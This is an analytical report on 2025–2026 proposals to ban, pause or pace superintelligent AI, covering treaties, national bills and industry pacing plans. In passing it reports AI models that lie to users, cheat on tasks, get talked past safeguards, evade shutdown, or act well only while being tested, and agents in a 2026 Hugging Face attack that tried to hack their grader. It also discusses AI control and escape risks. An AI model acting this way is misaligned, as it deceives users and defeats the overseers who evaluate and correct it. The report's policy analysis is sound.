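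People can also agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about the ban. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, and he wants tests and a government veto. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, believes the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is greater than 10 per cent, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Amodei and MIRI disagree mostly about whether developers can reduce the risk while they continue to build.

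### Why supporters distrust councils and slower development

Scher and colleagues object to oversight bodies because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". An aviation inspector can reject a wing because engineers know what makes wings break. Someone testing an AI can report how it behaved in the tests, but has no comparable theory for predicting what it will do elsewhere. A capable enough system might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over, so good results would be least reassuring for the most capable systems.

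The burden of proof therefore matters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October 2026, under which outside evaluators would examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the release presumably goes ahead, whereas a ban would stop the project. A council could put the burden on developers by refusing every system whose maker couldn't explain it, but at the frontier that would be hard to distinguish from a ban.

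After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of models before deployment. It later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models. Miotti also objects that these steps treat AI as a weapon that the wrong people might get, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, whoever built it. Browne makes the more practical point that Britain's AI Security Institute can evaluate models only when companies volunteer them.

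Slowing down appeals more to people who think superintelligence will come eventually whatever governments do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, takes this view and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially. They worry that it might be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is, and would rather plan for a long halt that leaders could end early.

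They also reject waiting until the danger is plain before stopping development. Researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Better methods have also been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five more years at that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²², which far more people could afford. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

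Another alternative is to build defences and adapt, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defence can eventually win, as perhaps in computer security, attackers might have years to exploit unsecured systems.

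### Whether alignment could be solved in time

Much of the case depends on the claim that developers will not learn to align superintelligence before they build it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend this claim. Their main evidence is that developers still struggle with easier problems. Users can talk models into ignoring their safeguards, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The break-ins during testing in 2026 are further examples.

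These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable. They are weaker evidence of how difficult the remaining problem is, because nobody has a superintelligence to study. This ignorance prevents a regulator from certifying a system as safe, and it also prevents anyone from showing that safety is unachievable.

Many people who think safe development is possible hope AI itself will help solve alignment. A company would train a system about as capable as a human researcher, check or confine it well enough to trust its work, and have many copies work on aligning a more capable successor, which would then help align the next one. OpenAI created a team to automate alignment research and later disbanded it. This work remains a major focus of Anthropic's alignment team.

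Scher and colleagues admit that the companies' plan to use AI to solve alignment "might work" if the companies had worked it out in detail and were far more cautious than they are now. They see two problems. The first systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. The early systems may also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get honest, useful work from systems that were trying to mislead them. A field called AI control studies how to do that.

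There could still be a range of capability in which a system can help a great deal but cannot escape. Nobody can answer from first principles whether that range exists, or whether a company in a race would stop inside it. MIRI's position is strongest as a claim about what to do while these questions remain open, because if the plan fails, everyone suffers the consequences, including people who never agreed to try it.

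Bengio is less pessimistic than MIRI. He thinks a method for controlling superintelligence may well exist and that society should make a huge effort to find it. In a 2024 essay, he argued for regulation, treaties and overlapping layers of protection, but mostly addressed people who saw no need to worry. He argues against expecting a superintelligence to be kind, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and bargains between groups hold only when neither can easily defeat the other. He cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and fossil fuels as reasons not to trust companies to build safe products. He tells those who fear losing to China that the harm from a rogue superintelligence would not stop at national borders.

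Bengio also thinks that anyone who sees nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. This standard would block many useful technologies if it were applied to every new one. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. Bengio's replies make the worry hard to dismiss, but they don't establish that alignment will be solved too late, and he doesn't claim that they do.

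### The October 2025 statement and ControlAI's campaign

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a pause in 2023, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would stop a company from building it even for private use. The prohibition would last until both scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supported going ahead. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it, an objection raised by the policy analyst Dean Ball.

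The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the best-known signatories. They include the AI researchers Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell; Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, from opposite sides of American politics; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several evangelical leaders also signed.

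The list includes none of the heads of the leading AI developers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk, which did not commit them to any specific action. A prohibition would stop work that their companies are pursuing. Miotti notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and has also described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company".

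In a poll the institute released alongside the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people can dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing superintelligence. The relevant figure is 64 per cent, although it comes from an organisation campaigning for the policy.

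The signatories describe what they signed differently. Williams described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of finding out how to advance safely toward superintelligence, while the actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far". They can all support the same prohibition today, but they might disagree sharply if scientists announced that they had solved alignment.

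ControlAI has tried to turn this broad support into legislation. It claims to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and counts over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of its campaign. These supporters may not all favor a ban, because Miotti describes them as calling for binding limits "up to a ban". The letter asking Burnham to back Sobel's bill had fewer signatories.

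According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), ControlAI drafted that bill. ControlAI also advised on the congressional one, the Turkish news site Mynet reports. Miotti acknowledges that a national law cannot stop another country from developing superintelligence, and sees international agreements as the only way to deal with that.

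## How the drafted bans would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the full text of a treaty of the kind Miotti calls for, with a commentary on each article. Under it, states would agree to stop the development of superintelligence. No government has adopted it. The group offers it as an illustration for future negotiators and calls its numbers best guesses, but it is much more detailed than a 2023 draft treaty or the bills now before Congress and the British Parliament.

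### What MIRI's agreement prohibits

Each country would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. It would also promise not to allow activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would be the last safe one. Members would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent development in countries outside the agreement.

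This requires more of members than the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nuclear-armed states promise not to pass on their weapons or help others get them. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. They think the world could not risk even one such failure with superintelligence.

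The draft defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector who found a secret training run would only have to show that it exceeded the size limit, without proving what its owner intended or what the model would have been able to do.

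### Limits on training

The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller one would need neither.

The agreement's upper limit is below the amount of computation many developers already use to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues describe models of this size as near but not at the frontier, yet the agreement would prohibit training either one. Both are below the congressional bill's usual threshold of 10²⁵, so the American pause would apparently allow developers to train models of that size.

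People could keep using existing models, but every company competing at the frontier would have to stop training new general-purpose models at close to the present scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one precedent for setting a limit below existing levels. It obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computing used in training instead. They set the limit low partly because of that uncertainty and partly because training methods keep improving. If better methods keep cutting the necessary computing by two-thirds a year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. If an agreement took three years to negotiate, the same limit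 would therefore be much weaker when it took effect than it would be now.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of a finished model, including every model that exists when the agreement takes effect. Without this rule, a company could keep improving a model it had trained with 10²⁶ operations the year before, as long as each new run stayed under the main limit.

Training runs between the two main thresholds would need approval in advance. Suppose a Canadian university wants to train a model using 5 × 10²² operations. Canada would first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's administrative agency, whose staff could examine all the training code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data centre and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The run could go ahead only if both countries'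 inspectors gave written permission. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

So the university would need the consent of two foreign governments and have to show its methods to both. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections might leak sensitive information. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, and some of these could exceed 10²⁴ operations. Either the United States or China could veto any exception.

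### Chips and research

Anyone with enough chips could train an illegal model in private, so the draft also allows more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. But three standard eight-H100 servers in the same building would exceed the limit. Chips in different places also count together if their owner networks them to work on the same job.

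At top speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, or four at a more realistic half speed. A prohibited run on unmonitored chips would therefore be very slow. The lower threshold gives much less protection, since the same chips could reach 10²² operations in one or two weeks. Their owner would be legally required to report the run, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips.

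Members would locate existing chips and track new ones. Scher and colleagues also discuss a harsher option, decommissioning the chips and the industry that makes them. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas a country that still had its chips could move quickly and leave others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to let the chips remain so that people could keep the benefits of present AI, but they admit this may not be the best balance.

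The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better methods can make AI more capable even without more computing power. If governments left research alone, they would have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored chips as methods improved. At the historical rate of progress, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to one in about two and a half years, and people would eventually be able to develop dangerous AI on home computers.

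Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would get little warning of another such jump.

The restrictions would cover research into more capable general-purpose AI or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Work on narrow applications could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. Their small number would make it easier to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

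But the draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models leaves out techniques, such as prompting, that don't change a trained model's weights. Companies could presumably still use these techniques to improve the performance of existing models, for example by letting a model work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues recognise that their agreement depends on capable models needing large amounts of training, and they see early signs that this may be changing. Controls on how people run models would have to be more intrusive than controls on training.

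### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, set the budget and approve inspections of suspected violations. It could admit other powerful states later, or invite them to its discussions. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so it can act quickly, and they start with the United States and China because no agreement would work without both.

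Council decisions would need the consent of both members, the United States and China. Suppose someone publishes a method that cuts the computation needed for training to a tenth. The director-general could respond at once by lowering the main limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, but this emergency cut would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If one country's companies stood to gain most from the new method, that country could withhold its approval and let the cut lapse. Either country could also block a decision to relax the limit, so the agreement would be hard to tighten or loosen.

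Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could prevent it from joining a ban. Scher and colleagues would copy Taiwan's arrangement with the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country or company that worked toward superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase that could cover sabotage or military force. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to minimize such action. Scher and colleagues would let enforcement go this far because they consider the creation of one superintelligence outside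 the agreement about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

The agreement has no fixed end date and could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and controls against misuse. World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

### Introducing the agreement in stages

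Scher and colleagues do not think governments are ready for any of this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, then adding more demanding measures as political support grows, until the full agreement is in force. They also expect several treaties rather than one. Nuclear arms control developed this way. An international conference adopted the IAEA's statute in 1956, the NPT took effect in 1970, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their arsenals.

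That took 35 years. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts for the automation of AI research with medians from 2028 to 2033, which would leave far less time. They also warn that delay lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. Governments may accept only a gradual approach, but its early stages do not limit training, so they would have to lead to the later ones quickly. The early stages would be most useful if they did work that the full agreement needs anyway, such as finding out where the chips are.

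### The 2023 compute cap

Before MIRI proposed its main limit, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a similar one, a worldwide moratorium on civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would require developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations to assess the risks, protect their systems from theft and accept outside audits. A single H100 running at full speed could reach 10²¹ operations in about twelve days, so national regulators would have had to supervise a great many projects.

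In some ways the 2023 draft is stricter than MIRI's. It prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit, as well as developing them. Read literally, it would require people to stop using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI's agreement would allow. It also explicitly bans human-level AI.

The draft contains much less on enforcement. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips, tell the UN Security Council about suspected dangerous projects, and negotiate in good faith to create an agency to carry out checks. They would settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. Each country would also hold regular emergency drills to test its ability to stop a training run or withdraw a dangerous model, a useful provision that MIRI's summary of its own plan does not emphasise.

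The two drafts also deal differently with better training methods. Miotti's draft would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, which is expected to fall. It has no separate restriction on research, which leaves researchers free but brings more people under the rules every year as the limit falls. To avoid that, MIRI's draft would restrict the work of thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. This is harsher on them but more likely to keep the ban confined to large data centres.

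### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed between its announcement and its introduction, and some press reports mix up the two. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the introduction to 3 September. But the sponsors' release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. The sponsors announced the introduction on 23 September, in a release that the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

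The definition of superintelligence changed too. The "match or exceed" wording comes from the summary that Sanders and Casar issued with the first announcement. The release of 23 September defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times also uses "exceeds". The AP received the bill before it was published, so the later wording is the better guide to the bill as introduced.

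The difference could decide whether a system is legal. An AI only as good as a decent professional in many fields would arguably fall under the earlier wording but not the later one. The new department's duties include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, so the earlier wording might have required it to destroy such systems.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but a system of approvals by the new department would later replace the pause on other advanced AI. A company could then in principle train a model far larger than any that exists today, if the department approved it and it was not superintelligent. MIRI's draft would keep such a model illegal until the whole agreement was relaxed.

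Casar has also highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he considers the measures against recursive self-improvement critical. These provisions could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence, since some current models already deceive their users. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or making unauthorised cyberattacks, so it could apparently deal with some cases without banning the whole system.

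The penalties apply to attempts to evade the rules as well as to open violations. The sponsors call the forced dissolution of a company the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms of up to 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders' office presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta, for example, said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could no longer keep a system safe.

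The new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The Los Angeles Times reports that Sanders compares this to the nuclear talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Unlike Reagan, he would have the United States stop first, and the bill does not make the pause conditional on an international agreement. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without one.

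### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, the Tuesday after the first American announcement. According to Mynet, he claimed it was the first bill in any G7 country's parliament that aimed to ban superintelligence. It did precede the American bill, which Sanders and Casar introduced two weeks later.

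The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. As Mondaq quotes it, the definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Because the definition does not compare AI with human ability, the bill might allow a system that outperformed every mathematician but had no means of interfering with the state, and ban a less capable one that could disable the government's communications.

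The government would also gain powers to monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence. Mondaq describes these as resources or inputs that someone could use to develop it, which would presumably include AI chips. Mynet describes them as AI systems that might lead to superintelligence. Under Mondaq's reading, ministers could act before training begins, much as they could under MIRI's chip controls. Under Mynet's, they would look for warning signs in finished models, as in the American bill.

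Neither account mentions a general pause or specific penalties. Both national bills would require their governments to seek a worldwide ban, and Sobel's bill calls on Britain to lead an international coalition for that purpose. According to Mondaq, the Commons was due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to go much further without government support.

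### How the four drafts compare

Heron, the imaginary hacking model from earlier, would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, thirty times the limit in either treaty, so neither would allow it. The American bill would stop the company from training Heron during the pause. Afterwards the company could submit a plan, and the department would have to approve or reject it before anyone knew what Heron could do. Under the British bill, Heron's legality would depend on whether it could seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities. Unless ministers had already restricted the chips or other inputs, the company might not find out whether Heron was legal until it had finished training it.

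| | Scope | Duration | Authority | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Training above 10²⁴ operations; further training of finished models above 10²³; research toward superintelligence | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | US-China Executive Council, with a technical body | Sanctions, then disruption of the work | Proposal; no government has adopted it |
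| Draft compute-cap treaty (2023) | Development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ operations; human-level AI and superintelligence | Until an agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | Member states, then an agency they would negotiate | Left largely to member states | Proposal; no government has adopted it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics; a pause on other advanced AI | Ban permanent; pause until the department and its rules are in place | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Forced dissolution of companies; up to 20 years in prison | In committee in both chambers; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
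| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligence, defined by its threat to national security; restrictions on precursors | No end date reported | UK government | None reported | Private member's bill without government support |

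## Slowing down or stopping only under set conditions

The American and British bills would forbid some AI development whether or not anything had gone wrong. Many people who fear the same dangers, including the heads of the largest AI developers, think a full ban is impossible to achieve or would mean giving up too much. But they also think development is moving faster than the work on safety, so they would slow it down or agree in advance on what should make everyone stop.

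### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. It also recommended independent audits before large training runs and a way of tracking large concentrations of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

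No pause followed. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, and said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Bill Gates didn't sign, because he doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Musk announced his own AI company a few months later. Yudkowsky thought the proposed pause was inadequate, since alignment might take decades. Some observers credit the letter with making governments take the subject more seriously, but a year later the institute pointed out that companies had kept investing heavily in larger models.

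In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down now but argues that it made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He thinks studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People who expect alignment to take decades might answer that any early start would have helped. But it is fair to ask of any pause how the extra time would be used, and the letter set no test that a laboratory had to pass before resuming.

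### Agreeing in advance when to stop

A conditional treaty lets development continue until a stated warning sign appears, then requires its members to stop. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Its members, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would judge when that point had come. During a halt, people could still use existing systems and develop narrow ones, such as those that search for new medicines.

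Governments could sign such a treaty without agreeing on whether or when AI will become dangerous. One that considers loss of control a fantasy gives up little by signing, because it expects never to have to stop, while one that thinks the danger is three years away gets a promise of a halt then.

The disagreement would return when somebody had to declare that the warning sign had appeared. If the treaty had been in force during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, one institute could have called it the warning sign, while another blamed a badly secured test of models still too weak to resist being shut down. The country whose companies were ahead would have had the most to lose from a halt, and so the most reason to blame the test.

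Negotiators could leave less room for argument by naming a test score in advance. But a model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, which is one reason Scher and colleagues reject waiting for danger to become obvious. A trigger set well below the dangerous level would be safer, but it would also stop useful work sooner, and the treaty would begin to resemble MIRI's.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, would instead prohibit particular AI behaviours and uses. It urged governments to agree on these prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, and Maria Ressa announced it at the UN. The organisers' examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without permission. A company could go on building more capable AI as long as neither it nor its systems crossed a line. This is easier to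 accept than a halt, but it relies on the company being able to prevent its systems from crossing the lines, which developers failed to do several times in 2026. The deadline is now only weeks away, and the UN's Global Dialogue doesn't meet again until May 2027.

### From pausing to pacing

By the summer of 2026, people inside the industry were talking less about pausing than about "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country, or everywhere, reach AI above a stated level of ability. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

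The concern here is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. In June, Anthropic asked AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case this began, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter seeking government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

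A post on the economics newsletter Noahpinion identifies three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. The post warns that slowing AI should not be taken lightly. But the letter sought only the means to slow down and committed no one to using them, which probably made it easier for the companies to endorse.

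On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is his alarm at how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack, where they sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

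That forecast is a guess, but there is now outside evidence about the speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason. If the estimate is right, halving the pace would only return the company to its speed of late 2025.

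Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with supervisors, so that the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

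OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the world might agree to limit how much the abilities of frontier AI grow each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about alignment, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time to test models more thoroughly and to learn what happens inside them.

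He doesn't want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, so he would restrict its access to advanced chips and do more to prevent the theft of models. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the extra year or two. Either the restrictions would have to widen that lead considerably, or China would have to slow down too.

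In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### A wait before the next generation

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay with an outline for legislation. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

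The point about authoritarian states is an objection to a unilateral pause and would largely disappear if China also paused, but the other two would remain. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't.

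Amodei's outline has five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a general power to control the pace of frontier AI development. The last would let the government block a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. Unlike his June proposal, the outline covers training and internal use as well as release, so a government could stop the makers of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, from running it on their own computers.

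The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Suppose a company needs six months to build a new model unaided, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. If researchers use each model as soon as it is ready, the first four arrive after 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months, and the gap between them halves each time. Now suppose they must wait three months before using a new model, working as before in the meantime. The four models then arrive after 6, 10.5, 13.5 and 15 months. The gaps still shrink, but the fourth model arrives nearly four months later, and people have three months to study each model before it speeds up the research.

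Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect with a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). By this estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

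OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing.

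Amodei treats safety mainly as a matter of building AI well, whereas Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". A limit on how smart AI may become could last much longer than one that ends when engineers solve alignment.

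OpenAI suggests measuring a model's ability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the pieces that actually come next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

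Perplexity has serious drawbacks as a basis for rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model far more useful without approaching its perplexity limit, much as it could under MIRI's limits on training. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

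### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives a first idea of what slowing down involves. OpenAI announced in August that, for two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, describes a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and a several-week pause in some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning.

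Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw these pauses as a direct result of the employees' letter. But the pauses also followed the summer's break-ins. Roon, a commentator on X whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped that next time companies would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

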